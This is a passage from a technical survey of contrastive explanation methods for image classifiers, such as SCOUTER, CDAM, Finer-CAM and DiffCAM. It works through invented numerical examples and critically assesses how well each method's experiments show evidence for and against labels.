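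The penalty also favors dark maps for unsupported labels. The classification loss depends only on differences between scores, so without the penalty a wrong label could have a fairly bright map, as long as the right label's score was even higher.

A map need not show all the evidence in a picture. Li and colleagues show a photograph of a hen and ask why it is not a cock. With a small λ, the model marks the feathers on the neck. With a larger λ, it marks the wattle, the flap of skin below the beak, although the feathers are just as visible. An unmarked region may be useless as evidence, or the model may have had enough evidence without it.

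### Switching from evidence for to evidence against

SCOUTER's last component is a sign e, which Li and colleagues set to +1 or −1 before training:

score(c) = e × Σₙ rₙ aₙ(c)

With e = +1, attention raises a label's score. The correct label needs the highest score, so training gives it a bright map and the other labels dark ones. With e = −1, attention lowers a label's score, so all scores are negative and the correct label needs the one closest to zero. Its map must be nearly blank, while each wrong label's map must highlight features that lower its score. Those features must be rare in images of the label's own class, because otherwise the label would also score too low when it was correct.

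In an invented example of the calculation, a handwritten 7 has three regions with strengths 3, 1 and 2. The first region contains the horizontal stroke.

| Sign | Label | Attention to the three regions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = +1 | "7" | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 3.00 |
| e = +1 | "1" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| e = −1 | "7" | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | −(0.06 + 0.02 + 0.04) = −0.12 |
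| e = −1 | "1" | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −(2.7 + 0.05 + 0.10) = −2.85 |

If these are the only two labels, softmax over the scores gives "7" a probability of about 94% whether e is +1 or −1. With e = +1, the horizontal stroke is bright in the map for "7" and explains why the digit is a 7. With e = −1, the same stroke is bright in the map for "1" and explains why the digit is not a 1.

If the weights in each of the first two rows of the example had to sum to one, "7" would have weights of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09 and a score of 2.73. "1" would have a weight of one third on each region and a score of 2.00 instead of 0.30. The model would still predict "7", but with a probability of 67%, and the map for "1" would show moderate attention everywhere instead of almost none.

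Trained models produce maps of both kinds. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found that the positive version gave weak support to some wrong labels that resembled the digit. One untidy 5 had some support for "6" in its lower half, and the circles in a 0 and an 8 gave some support for "9". These maps show what evidence there was for a rejected label. An almost blank map, like the one for "1" in the third column of the table, shows that the model detected little evidence for the label, but it doesn't show what evidence would have been needed.

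The negative version is meant to show contrary evidence, and in several cases it does. For a 9, it highlights the parts without which the digit would look like a 1 or a 7. To explain why a dog belongs to one of two similar retriever breeds and not the other, it marks the eyes and ears. But for a handwritten 1, the slots of all the other digits attend to the top end of the vertical stroke, so the explanation for rejecting "4" is the same as for rejecting "8". This is contrary evidence only in that it identifies the digit as a 1, which lets the model reject every other label because the labels are mutually exclusive.

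When the image shows a 6, the negative map for "2" marks the vertical stroke, which a 2 does not have. Li and colleagues say the map also responds to the absence of the horizontal stroke at the bottom of a 2. A negative map can therefore combine features that shouldn't be there with places where an expected feature is missing, although these are different reasons for the model to reject the label.

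### Explained area and class similarity

If SCOUTER's maps reflect the strength of the evidence, a label that resembles the true one should have more positive evidence and less negative evidence than a label that doesn't. Li and colleagues tested this on the 100 ImageNet categories with λ = 10. They measured similarity with WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The similarity of two labels is twice the depth of their closest shared ancestor, divided by the sum of the labels' depths. For example, two labels at depth 10 whose closest shared ancestor is at depth 9 have a similarity of 0.9, which is the threshold for "highly similar". Labels between 0.7 and 0.9 count as similar, and the rest as dissimilar.

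| Version | True label | Highly similar | Similar | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (e = +1) | 0.0476 | 0.0259 | 0.0093 | 0.0039 |
| Negative (e = −1) | 0.0097 | 0.0141 | 0.0185 | 0.0204 |

Both rows follow the expected order. A softmax map couldn't show either trend, because its total is the same for every label. But the result is weaker evidence for the content of the maps. A label's score is the sum of its attention over the regions, weighted by their strengths, so a label with a larger area will usually have a score further from zero. A classifier that had learned to give similar labels similar scores would tend to produce this pattern wherever in the image its attention fell. Also, WordNet measures similarity of meaning, which doesn't always match similarity of appearance.

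The positive maps separate the labels more clearly than the negative maps do. The true label's positive map has about twelve times the area of a dissimilar label's. In the negative version, a dissimilar label's map has only about twice the area of the true label's, which should be close to blank. Nearly half the area in a typical negative map of a dissimilar label is therefore no more than the model also marks against the correct label. To judge whether a region counts against a label, one would want to check that it is dark in the true label's negative map.

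### The positive and negative maps come from different models

The sign e is fixed during training, so switching it afterwards does not produce the other map. Li and colleagues trained the positive and negative versions separately. Each has its own convolutional features, region strengths and slots, although the worked example used the strengths 3, 1 and 2 for both. The two versions have similar accuracy, but they can be wrong about different images. Even when they agree, the positive and negative maps explain separate decisions by different models.

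The positive version does not directly show what counted against a label. Its region strengths and weights are all at least zero, so no region can lower a score in its formula. Contrary evidence could still act indirectly. For example, the cowbird's slot might collect information about an orange belly in the first round and then, after the update, match every region poorly. The final map would be dark all over and would not show that the belly was the cause. The negative version has the opposite limitation, because evidence for a label can act only by dimming that label's map.

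Li and colleagues note that even in their test on eye images, which had only two labels, the evidence for "glaucoma" may differ from the evidence against "normal", because each version learns only some of the available patterns.

SCOUTER accounts exactly for the gap between two labels' scores if both scores come from the same version. In the positive rows of the worked example, "7" leads "1" by 2.70. The first region contributes 3 × (0.9 − 0.05) = 2.55 of this, and the other two contribute 0.05 and 0.10. This calculation requires the region strengths as well as both attention maps. SCOUTER's training also becomes unstable beyond about 100 classes, which limits the number of labels it can be used with.

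### Grad-CAM with the gradients reversed

A post-hoc method can take both kinds of evidence from one trained model. Grad-CAM discards the negative part of its map, and reversing the sign of the gradients keeps that part instead:

G⁻ᶜ(x, y) = ReLU(−Σₖ aₖᶜ fₖ(x, y))

Suppose a network has one feature that responds to black, with a weight of 0.8 for "Bronzed Cowbird", and another that responds to orange, with a weight of −0.5. On the oriole's wing, the black feature has a strength of 2 and the orange feature 0, so the weighted sum is 1.6. On the belly, black is 0 and orange is 3, which gives −1.5. Where the wing meets the belly, both have a strength of 2, and the sum is 0.6. The ordinary map shows the wing at 1.6 and the boundary at 0.6. The reversed map shows only the belly, at 1.5. The orange at the boundary lowers the sum there from 1.6 to 0.6, but neither map shows it as evidence against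 the label, because the black outweighs it.

The reversed map addresses whether the picture contains evidence against the cowbird, since it comes from the cowbird's own logit. It can't show what was missing in this example, because a feature that responds to a dark breast would have a strength of zero and wouldn't appear on the map with either sign. It also doesn't explain why the model predicted the oriole, because it doesn't involve the oriole's logit.

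Li and colleagues compared ordinary and reversed maps on ImageNet, using the true label for the ordinary map and the least similar label for the reversed one. They measured how much each map changed when they slightly altered the image. Grad-CAM scored 0.07 for the ordinary map and 0.55 for the reversed one, so the reversed map was much less stable. Smooth Grad-CAM++, a variant, scored 0.06 when reversed, which suggests that reversed maps aren't inherently unstable. But in a photograph of a hammerhead shark, the variant's reversed map did not highlight the head, which was the main difference between the shark and the label in question.

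### CDAM, a signed version of the attention map

Class-discriminative attention maps, or CDAM, do something similar for vision transformers. The method starts from an ordinary classifier with a single [CLS] query. Brocki and colleagues take the vectors that enter the last attention layer, after normalisation, and give patch i the score

Sᵢ(c) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × ∂sᶜ/∂Tᵢⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the vector of patch i and sᶜ is the label's logit. A positive score marks evidence for the label and a negative score marks evidence against it. The score estimates how much the patch contributes to the logit, and it would be exact if the logit depended on these numbers only linearly.

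In the simplified last layer described earlier, with the attention weights held fixed, the formula reduces to

Sᵢ(c) = αᵢ (wᶜ · vᵢ)

This is the patch's own term in the logit, so CDAM restores the part of the calculation that an attention map leaves out, as the products sₙαₙ(c) would for INTR.

Brocki and colleagues observed that a patch with no attention always had a CDAM score of zero. They could not explain this, because in the full formula a patch also affects the logit by changing the attention weights, and they saw no reason for that effect to vanish. It vanishes because of the softmax formula. When the match between patch i and the [CLS] query changes slightly, the weight of patch i changes at the rate αᵢ(1 − αᵢ), and the weight of any other patch m changes at the rate −αₘαᵢ. Both rates are zero when αᵢ is zero, so a patch that gets no attention from the [CLS] query has a CDAM score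 of zero for every label.

The method covers only the last transformer block and the classifier. If an earlier block had detected an orange belly and stored that information in the [CLS] vector, no patch would receive a negative score for it.

To test whether the maps depend on the label, Brocki and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, such as a golden retriever and a tench (a fish). They blurred the pixels from the highest map score to the lowest, then in reverse, and recorded the logit of one object's label each time. The difference between the two runs is large when the map ranks pixels well. They then repeated both runs using the other object's map to order the pixels, still recording the first object's logit. A method that gives both labels the same map scores 0, because swapping the maps changes nothing, and the attention map scored 0. CDAM scored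 739, compared with 681 for a transformer version of Grad-CAM.

CDAM's result with the right map was 632, so with the wrong map it must have been 632 − 739 = −107. In the tench example, a negative value means that blurring the pixels that score lowest on the retriever's map lowers the tench logit more than blurring those that score highest. Brocki and colleagues conclude that evidence for one object is counter-evidence for the other. The measurement supports only part of this conclusion, namely that pixels with negative scores for "golden retriever" tend to support "tench". The formula is designed to find evidence that lowers a label's own logit, but this test did not record the logit for "golden retriever".

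A variant of CDAM replaces the label's logit with the image's similarity to the average of a set of example pictures. When the examples were 30 pictures of African elephants, the map of another elephant photograph had negative scores on parts of the trunk. With 30 zebras instead, the wrinkles on the trunk had positive scores, apparently because the model represents wrinkles and stripes similarly.

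### Negative evidence measured in bits

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, avoid gradients altogether. They compare the label's probability with and without each patch of 8 by 8 pixels:

evidence(c, i) = log₂ [p(c given the whole image) / p(c given the image without patch i)]

Values are in bits, so a patch that halves the label's probability has a value of −1 and one that doubles it has a value of +1. The map can be made for any label, and because it is computed from the classifier's outputs alone, it covers the whole model.

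A classifier can't process an image with a hole in it, so a removed patch has to be filled with something. Yi and colleagues show why the filling matters with a photograph of a ptarmigan, for which the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the background with random pixel values lowered this to 0.16, while doing the same to part of the bird lowered it only to 0.19. The patch's unnatural appearance had more effect than the loss of what it replaced. Yi and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to fill a patch plausibly based on its surroundings, and averaged the classifier's probability over eight such fillings.

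In one of their examples, the classifier labelled a photograph of an ox as a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. The map for "ox" has positive values on the face and negative values on the horns, while the map for "hartebeest" has positive values on the horns. Yi and colleagues explain that every hartebeest in the training photographs has horns, but not every ox does. This is a fuller answer to "why not ox?" than an attention map could give, because it separates the region that supported "ox" from the region that counted against it.

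The map uses probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the horns lowered the ox's own logit. In the earlier oriole example, the invented logits were 4 for the oriole, 2 for the cowbird and 1 for the blackbird. Suppose that replacing the orange belly lowers the oriole's logit to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The cowbird's probability rises from 11.4% to 42.2%, so the belly has a value of −1.9 bits for "Bronzed Cowbird", although it had no effect on the cowbird's logit. A negative value may mean that a region counts against the label, that it helps a rival, or both. CDAM and reversed Grad-CAM use the label's own logit, so they don't mix the two effects.

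The method can also miss evidence that covers a large area. Yi and colleagues point out that a patch gets a high value only if it is relevant to the label and hard to predict from its surroundings. If a bird's whole belly is orange, the network will fill a gap in the middle with more orange. The label's probability then hardly changes, so the patch gets a value near zero even if the belly as a whole determined the prediction. Larger patches reduce this problem but make the map coarser.

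Yi and colleagues tested whether the negative regions had a negative effect by removing them from ImageNet test images a portion at a time. As they removed more of the negative evidence, the average probability of the classifier's top prediction rose. This test goes further than the map, which is built by removing only one patch at a time, but it relies on the same kind of measurement. It also covers only the label that the classifier chose. In a photograph of a bell tower labelled "bell cote", for example, the negative evidence was a clock, and the result is consistent with the classifier becoming more confident in its answer when such an object is removed. A corresponding test for a rejected label would remove the horns from the ox and record whether "ox" became more probable.

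## Maps of what separates two similar labels

An explanation of why a model answered A rather than B has to account for the gap between the two logits, which in an ordinary classifier is

sᴬ − sᴮ = (wᴬ − wᴮ) · x

A feature with the same weight for both labels cancels out, and similar species often have many such features. *Finer-CAM* gives the example of a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak and the similar label "Grandala". Both birds have blue bodies and differ mainly in the colour of their wings. The Grad-CAM maps for the two labels are nearly identical and concentrate on the body. *CASE* (2025) reports the same problem for the two highest-scoring labels of an image, even when the labels have very different meanings. It proposes a test that measures how much the top-ranked positions in the two labels' maps overlap. But a large overlap doesn't prove that a method is faulty, because two correct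 maps have to overlap on the blue body if it raises both logits.

Suppose two invented species are alike except that one has yellow eyes and the other red, and a classifier is given a photograph of the yellow-eyed one. Its plumage feature has a strength of 3 on the body and a weight of 1.0 for both labels. Its yellow-eye feature has a strength of 2 at the eye and weights of 0.9 for the yellow-eyed label and −0.1 for the red-eyed label. Its red-eye feature has these two weights reversed, but its strength is zero everywhere in this photograph. If the body and the eye each fill one position, CAM gives the yellow-eyed label 3.0 on the body and 1.8 at the eye, and the red-eyed label 3.0 and −0.2. The body is the brightest region in both maps, but the entire difference of 2.0 between the labels comes from the eye.

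### INTR with only two active queries

Because INTR's class queries exchange information, a label's map can depend on which other labels are candidates. Paul and colleagues reason that a query needs both coarse and fine patterns to distinguish its label from all the others, but might concentrate on the fine ones when the only alternative is a similar label.

Paul and colleagues tried this on a butterfly data set with 65 labels, using a photograph of *Heliconius melpomene* and the rival label *Heliconius elevatus*, a species that looks almost the same. They produced the maps for *melpomene* once with all the queries active and once with only the queries for these two species active and the other 63 set to zero vectors. The second set of maps highlighted subtle details of the pattern. The researchers report that these details match the places where biologists locate the differences, which are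 marked by arrows on pictures of the two species.

The evidence is a by-eye comparison on one test photograph. Small bright spots from several attention heads could land on some of the arrows by chance, and the paper doesn't measure how likely that is. A stronger test would pair *melpomene* with other similar labels and check whether the maps move to the marks that separate each new pair.

Even if the match is real, the two-query maps don't necessarily explain the original prediction, because setting the other queries to zero changes the calculation. Paul and colleagues point out that the exchange between queries can help tell similar labels apart. With suitable matrices, a query takes in more information from dissimilar queries than from similar ones, so two similar queries can become distinct through their different relations to the rest. If the full model separates *melpomene* from *elevatus*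 partly in this way, setting the other queries to zero removes part of the process the maps were meant to explain.

Zeroed queries also still take part in attention. In the simplest form of attention, a zeroed query has an inner product of 0 with every other query, and softmax still gives it a positive weight. If the *melpomene* query has an inner product of 2 with itself and with the *elevatus* query, the 63 zeroed queries receive 81% of its attention weight in the first exchange. Paul and colleagues don't describe any training with zeroed queries, so the model may behave unusually with them.

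### Prompt-CAM with only two prompts

Chowdhury and colleagues restrict Prompt-CAM in a similar way, which they call Focused Prompt-CAM. At inference, they feed in only the prompts for the true label and one chosen rival. Their example is a photograph of what the figure calls a "Bronzed Blackbird" (apparently the Bronzed Cowbird), which they compare in turn with the Scarlet Tanager, the Red-winged Blackbird and the Brewer Blackbird. The model needs more traits to recognise the bird as the rival becomes more similar. It needs the difference in the eyes only for the Brewer Blackbird, the most similar of the three.

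To find which traits a prediction needs, Chowdhury and colleagues flatten the true label's attention maps one head at a time, replacing each head's weights with equal weights on all patches. At each step they choose the head whose flattening leaves the label's score highest. They stop when flattening any further head would change the prediction, and the remaining heads show the traits that were needed. With only two prompts, the prediction changes only when the chosen rival wins. The Scarlet Tanager label has little support in a photograph of a dark bird, so many heads can be flattened before it wins. The number of remaining traits therefore partly reflects how far behind the rival's score was at the start. The presence of the eye among the remaining traits is more informative, because it suggests that the Brewer Blackbird would win without attention to the eye.

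Leaving out prompts probably changes the maps themselves much less in Prompt-CAM than in INTR. In the Deep version, the class prompts enter only at the last layer, so a prompt's query depends on that prompt alone, and the patches' keys come from the earlier layers. As long as those layers keep their own prompts, removing another label's prompt can't change how a label divides its attention among the patches in any one head. If the eye has twice the weight of the wing with 200 prompts, that ratio stays the same with two. The removal only changes how much attention goes to patches rather than to other prompts, which changes the label's score. Chowdhury and colleagues say that the score and the order of the least important heads change. So the eye map was probably already among the twelve, and the comparison with the Brewer Blackbird brought it into the selection.

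The simplified formula for both models also gives a contrast without removing any label. With sₙ as the score of patch n, the gap is

logit(A) − logit(B) = Σₙ sₙ [αₙ(A) − αₙ(B)]

Suppose the eye patch in the invented photograph has a score of 2.0 and a single plumage patch has a score of 0.5. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the yellow-eyed label, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the red-eyed label. The eye then adds 1.0 to the gap and the plumage subtracts 0.25. A map of these terms would explain the prediction made with all the labels present, within the limits of the formula, but both papers show attention maps instead.

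### Finer-CAM and the gradient of a logit difference

Finer-CAM makes the comparison after training, on an ordinary classifier. It keeps Grad-CAM's procedure but takes the gradient of a difference between two logits, so the importance weight of feature k becomes

aₖᴬ'ᴮ = the average over positions of ∂(sᴬ − γsᴮ)/∂fₖ(x, y) = aₖᴬ − γaₖᴮ

The map is ReLU(Σₖ aₖᴬ'ᴮ fₖ(x, y)), as before. The number γ sets the strength of the comparison. At γ = 0 the result is the ordinary Grad-CAM map, and at γ = 1 a feature that matters equally to both labels contributes nothing. The method needs no photograph of the other species, because the classifier's weights for that label are enough.

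In the eye-colour example, γ = 1 gives 0 on the body and 2.0 at the eye, which is exactly the gap. With the default γ of 0.6, the body has 1.2 and the eye has 1.92. The eye is now brighter than the body, but 40% of the shared evidence remains on the map. A reader who takes every highlighted region as a difference between the species would wrongly conclude that their plumage differs.

The subtraction has to come before ReLU. If Grad-CAM finished both maps first, ReLU would already have changed the red-eyed label's −0.2 at the eye to zero, and the difference would be 1.8 instead of 2.0. The missing 0.2 is the amount by which the yellow eye counted against the red-eyed label. *Finer-CAM* reports that subtracting finished maps gives noisy results, while subtracting the weights gives clean backgrounds.

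*Divisive Decisions* (2025), which uses such maps to train classifiers with two labels, likewise subtracts the raw CAM maps and only then rescales the result:

difference map = norm(t − f)

Here t is the map for the correct label, f is the map for the incorrect one, and norm rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Without a ReLU, evidence for the incorrect label stays in the calculation, but the rescaling changes how shared evidence looks. Differences of −1, 0 and 2 become 0, 0.33 and 1, so a region that doesn't affect the choice between the labels appears grey.

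The regions that Finer-CAM highlights in a photograph depend on which similar label it compares with the target label. For an Andean Siskin, a small yellow finch, Grad-CAM highlights the yellow neck and chest. The birds with the three most similar labels also have yellow bodies, and Finer-CAM highlights the wing when the comparison is with the Patagonian Sierra Finch, the head when it is with the Canary, and the back when it is with the Bananaquit. By default, Finer-CAM averages the weighted features over three similar labels. The resulting map is more comprehensive, but it no longer shows which region distinguishes the target from each similar label.

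Reversing the subtraction gives a map of whatever in the photograph favours the rival. *Finer-CAM* shows examples in which this map locates traits of the similar species. In the eye-colour example, the reversed map is blank at γ = 1, because nothing in the photograph favours the red-eyed label. As with reversed Grad-CAM, the missing red eye does not show up in the map, whichever way the subtraction is done. *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map* (2025) extends contrast maps to object detectors, comparing different predictions within one scene.

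### Masking the top 5% of pixels

To check whether the highlighted pixels separate the labels, *Finer-CAM* masks the top 5% of them and records the relative confidence drop:

RD = (pᴬ before − pᴬ after) − (pᴮ before − pᴮ after)

This is the amount by which A's lead in probability shrinks. In the earlier invented example, the logits are 4 for the oriole, 2 for the cowbird and 1 for the blackbird. If masking the orange belly lowers the oriole's logit to 2 and doesn't change the others, the oriole and the cowbird are tied and RD is 0.73. If masking the black wings instead lowers both the oriole's and the cowbird's logits by 2, the oriole's probability still falls by 18 percentage points, but RD is only 0.15.

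The test used a linear classifier on top of CLIP, an image network trained on pictures with captions.

| Data set | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| CUB | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| FishVista | 0.177 | 0.193 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 |

The gains are consistent but small, about a tenth of the baseline on four data sets and a sixth on Aircraft. They also appear when the comparison is added to two other CAM methods. With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, the only reversal at 5% was on Birds-525, where the comparison lowered the result of Score-CAM, a variant that doesn't use gradients, from 0.042 to 0.036.

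The measure is close to what Finer-CAM optimises. The method selects features that raise A's logit relative to B's, and the test measures whether masking those regions reduces A's lead over the most similar label. *Finer-CAM* acknowledges this for the comparison with the second-ranked label, which scored highest on Birds-525, at 0.198. The score was 0.178 with the third-ranked label as the rival and 0.174 with the fourth, the same as Grad-CAM. This suggests that a contrast map is useful mainly for the rival it was made for. The deletion score removes more and more pixels and tracks only A's probability. Finer-CAM and Grad-CAM barely differed on it (0.076 and 0.079 on Birds-525, where lower is better).

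A larger drop shows that the classifier relies on a region to separate two labels, but not which trait it uses there. *Finer-CAM* therefore compares some maps with known differences between species. For a pair of CUB species, it uses CLIP to locate the three attributes that differ most, each from a text prompt and again by subtraction (for example, "red epaulets" minus "bird"). In one case, the classifier's map mainly covered the crest, one of the three attributes. Where the classifier's map and the attribute maps disagree, the classifier may be using something else, or the attribute list may be incomplete. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because both kinds of map come from the same CLIP image features.

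Finer-CAM helps little when the classifier is wrong. In the failure cases, Grad-CAM highlights large areas outside the object, often after an incorrect prediction, and Finer-CAM doesn't correct this. The CLIP classifier labelled only 58.4% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% of those in Birds-525.

### DiffCAM and the reference group

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a photograph with a group of other photographs instead of comparing two logits. The motivating example is a student who fails a language test. Passing depends mostly on writing, so a gradient method attributes the failure to writing. But this student writes as well as the average student who passed and reads much worse, so a comparison with that group attributes the failure to reading.

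Let z be the photograph's feature vector, averaged over positions, and μ the average of the same vector over the reference group. DiffCAM looks for a set of feature weights w that puts the photograph far from the group's average while keeping the group close together:

J(w) = (w · z − w · μ)² / Σᵢ (w · zᵢ − w · μ)²

Here zᵢ is the vector of reference photograph i. The supplement to *DiffCAM* sets the derivative of J to zero and obtains

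w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

where S is a matrix that records how much the features vary within the group. The method adds a small constant to S so that the inverse is stable. The map is then the weighted sum Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y), as in CAM. To ask "why not B?", one uses photographs of B as the group.

For the yellow-eyed bird, the group would be photographs of the red-eyed species. If the features vary independently, each weight is the photograph's difference from the group average divided by the variation within the group. Suppose the yellow-eye feature is 0.2 above the average with a variation of only 0.01, while the plumage feature is 0.3 above the average with a variation of 0.6. The weights are then 20 and 0.5, and the map's value is 40 at the eye and 1.5 on the body. DiffCAM gives the plumage less weight, even though it differed more, because plumage varies a lot among red-eyed birds. The map again doesn't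 show that the red eye is missing.

This calculation uses neither the classifier's weights nor its prediction. Li, Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the method also works on networks not trained to classify. But it is a weakness when the aim is to explain why the model chose A, because DiffCAM would highlight the yellow eye even if the classifier gave eye colour the same weight for both species. It would also highlight an unusual background in the photograph if the reference group lacked it.

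### Comparing with a photograph of the rival

Two earlier methods use a photograph of the rival species as well, so they can show the red eye that the other maps leave out. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply three maps:

d(x, y) = gᴬ(x, y) × [max gᴮ − gᴮ(x, y)] × h(x, y)

Here gᴬ and gᴮ are importance maps for the two labels, and h is a similar map for the classifier's confidence. The product is large in regions that matter for A, matter little for B, and contribute to a confident decision. If we leave out the confidence map and set negative values to zero, the body in the eye-colour example scores 3.0 × (3.0 − 3.0) = 0 and the eye scores 1.8 × (3.0 − 0) = 5.4. Exchanging A and B and repeating the calculation on a photograph of the red-eyed species highlights the red eye. Together, the two maps show the trait that was present and the one that B would have needed.

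Multiplication can hide a difference that subtraction would show. If the yellow eye had a weight of 0 for the yellow-eyed label and −1 for the red-eyed one, it would still create the whole gap of 2.0. Finer-CAM with γ = 1 would show 2.0 at the eye, but *SCOUT* would show nothing there because its first factor is zero.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, search for the smallest exchange of regions that changes the prediction. They take a photograph I labelled A and a photograph I′ labelled B, and edit the feature grid of the first:

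f* = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

The vector a has a 1 for each position to replace and a 0 for each position to keep, ∘ multiplies position by position, and P selects which region of the second photograph supplies each replacement. The goal is to make the classifier answer B with as few replacements as possible. In the eye-colour example, replacing the yellow eye with the red one is enough. The yellow-eyed label then has −0.2 at the eye and the red-eyed label has 1.8, so the yellow-eyed label's lead of 2.0 becomes a deficit of 2.0. The explanation consists of the two eyes, one marked in each photograph.

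This method tests its edits by running the rest of the classifier on the edited features and confirming that the prediction changes. However, the edited grid may not correspond to any real photograph, which is why Li, Zhao and colleagues object to such artificial features. The result also depends on the second photograph. If the bird in it has its eyes closed, the search has to use a feature other than the eyes to change the prediction.

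Li, Zhao and colleagues compared DiffCAM on CUB with the region-swapping method of Goyal and colleagues and with GALORE, a later framework by Wang and Vasconcelos, using labelled body parts as the correct answer. With randomly chosen rival species, precision was 0.83 for DiffCAM, 0.81 for GALORE and 0.77 for region swapping. With similar rivals, it fell to 0.61, 0.60 and 0.57 respectively. All three methods were less precise for the pairs that most need a contrastive explanation, and this drop of about 0.2 was much larger than the differences between the methods.

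The methods' results would differ more if the classifier ignored eye colour and told the two species apart by the reeds behind one of them. Finer-CAM and *SCOUT* would highlight the reeds, and region swapping would replace them with background from the other photograph. DiffCAM could also highlight the eye, since the birds' features still differ there.

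## Experiments that edit the image or the attention

Interventions test whether a highlighted region affects the model's decision, which the attention map alone cannot show. For example, if a classifier tells two similar bird species apart by the reeds behind one of them, painting out the reeds should change its answer, but recolouring the bird's eye should not.

Researchers can edit either the photograph or the attention weights. Editing the photograph tests every step from the pixels to the label, including the layers where patches exchange information. Editing the attention weights leaves the patch features unchanged, so it tests only the steps from the map to the score.

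### Removing and recolouring traits

Paul and colleagues edited photographs of birds using the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's descriptions of each species' traits. After they removed the red spots from a Red-winged Blackbird, INTR no longer predicted that species. When they recoloured a Baltimore Oriole's belly to look like an Orchard Oriole's, INTR predicted Orchard Oriole. In an example from the appendix, they recoloured a Scarlet Tanager's wings and tail to match a Summer Tanager's, and INTR predicted Summer Tanager. Chowdhury and colleagues removed the red spot from a Red-winged Blackbird to make it resemble a Bronzed Cowbird, and Prompt-CAM predicted Bronzed Cowbird.

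Each of these four edits was made to a single photograph. No rate over a test set is reported for any of them, and the supplement to the Prompt-CAM paper contains no more edits. The figures don't indicate how the photographs were chosen. The results therefore show that changing a single trait can change the answer, but not how often it does.

For these four photographs, the edits still provide more information about a rejected label than a map can. Changing the belly colour was enough to make INTR predict "Orchard Oriole", which it had rejected, so its original choice between the two orioles depended on the belly. But the figure gives only the predictions, so it doesn't show whether removing the red spot lowered the blackbird's logit, raised the cowbird's, or both.

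The edits are weaker evidence about the maps. Paul and colleagues report that INTR's maps changed drastically at the edited parts, and Chowdhury and colleagues report that Prompt-CAM no longer highlighted the place where the red spot had been. But Chowdhury and colleagues don't make clear whether the maps made after the edit are for the blackbird label or the cowbird label. If they are for the cowbird label, that label's maps may have been dark there before the edit too.

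The four figures also lack a control. An ordinary classifier with no class queries might well give the same answers, since the edits make one species look like another. Testing a map requires editing a bright region and a dark region of similar size, then comparing the effects on that label's logit. If the map for a rejected label such as "Bronzed Cowbird" shows support for that label, removing the bright region should lower the cowbird's logit. Insertion and deletion scores, which both papers report, come from a similar test that adds or removes pixels in order of their weight on the map.

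### Flattening one attention head at a time

In the largest intervention on either model, introduced with Focused Prompt-CAM, Chowdhury and colleagues flatten the true label's attention maps one head at a time. They call this blurring, although it changes the attention weights and not the photograph. In each round, they test flattening each remaining head separately, then permanently flatten the one that lowers the label's score least.

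An invented example with four heads illustrates the result. The true label leads its closest rival by 2.1, and flattening heads 1 to 4 lowers the true label's logit by 0.2, 0.5, 1.6 and 1.8 respectively. The table gives the lead that would remain after flattening each head.

| Heads already flat | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | – | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
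| 1 and 2 | – | – | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The procedure flattens head 1, then head 2, and stops with heads 3 and 4 intact. The main paper describes the remaining traits as sufficient for the classification, and the supplement describes them as necessary and sufficient. Heads 3 and 4 are sufficient because the prediction does not change when the other two are flat. They are necessary only in a weak sense, because the first row shows that the model could lose either one and still give the right answer as long as heads 1 and 2 were intact. In the real model, the losses also may not simply add up, because an MLP processes the combined output of the heads. The search could then miss a smaller sufficient set of heads.

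Chowdhury and colleagues also ran the procedure on all correctly classified photographs of a species and plotted the true label's probability as they flattened more heads. They conclude that about four of the twelve heads are critical for most species in CUB. For the Yellow-breasted Chat, the probability drops sharply once eight heads are flat, and the two most important heads focus on the yellow breast and the lower belly. The top two heads attend to the black pattern on the face and the red belly for the Cardinal, and to the red head and the shape of the neck for the Red-faced Cormorant.

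These curves are better evidence than the four edited photographs, because they cover many images and show that the true label's score depends on where its attention falls. However, the procedure ranks heads by the score alone, so it doesn't test whether the bright patches within a head matter more than the dim ones. Someone still has to look at the map to link a head to a trait such as the yellow breast. Because the patch features stay fixed, the procedure also can't detect whether a patch stores information about another part of the picture.

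The procedure provides little evidence about rejected labels because it flattens only the true label's maps. One could also flatten the cowbird's maps on an oriole photograph and record the cowbird's logit. If the logit rose or hardly changed, the bright regions in those maps would not support "Bronzed Cowbird", even if they appeared to.

### Deleting the largest attention weights

Serrano and Smith tested individual attention weights by setting the largest one to zero and rescaling the rest. In 84% to 90% of the test texts, depending on the data set, neither removing the sentence with the largest weight nor removing a random one changed their main text model's prediction. This happened even though the final attention layer usually covered ten or fewer sentences, few enough that losing the top one might be expected to matter.

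The outcome depended on how far information had spread before the attention layer. When a recurrent encoder mixed information across the whole text, the prediction often stayed the same until most of the attention weights had been removed. It changed much sooner when each word's vector included information from only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. INTR is closer to the recurrent models in this respect, because its patches have already exchanged information before the class queries attend to them.

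Paul and colleagues claim that manipulating INTR's attention would notably alter its prediction, but they base this on their formula and don't describe an experiment. The nearest substitute is flattening Prompt-CAM's heads, which does eventually change the prediction. The procedure flattens the least important heads first, which delays the change as long as possible. The Yellow-breasted Chat keeps its label until about eight of the twelve heads are flat, but that doesn't mean attention is unimportant. Flattening the most important heads first would show how few are enough to change the prediction.

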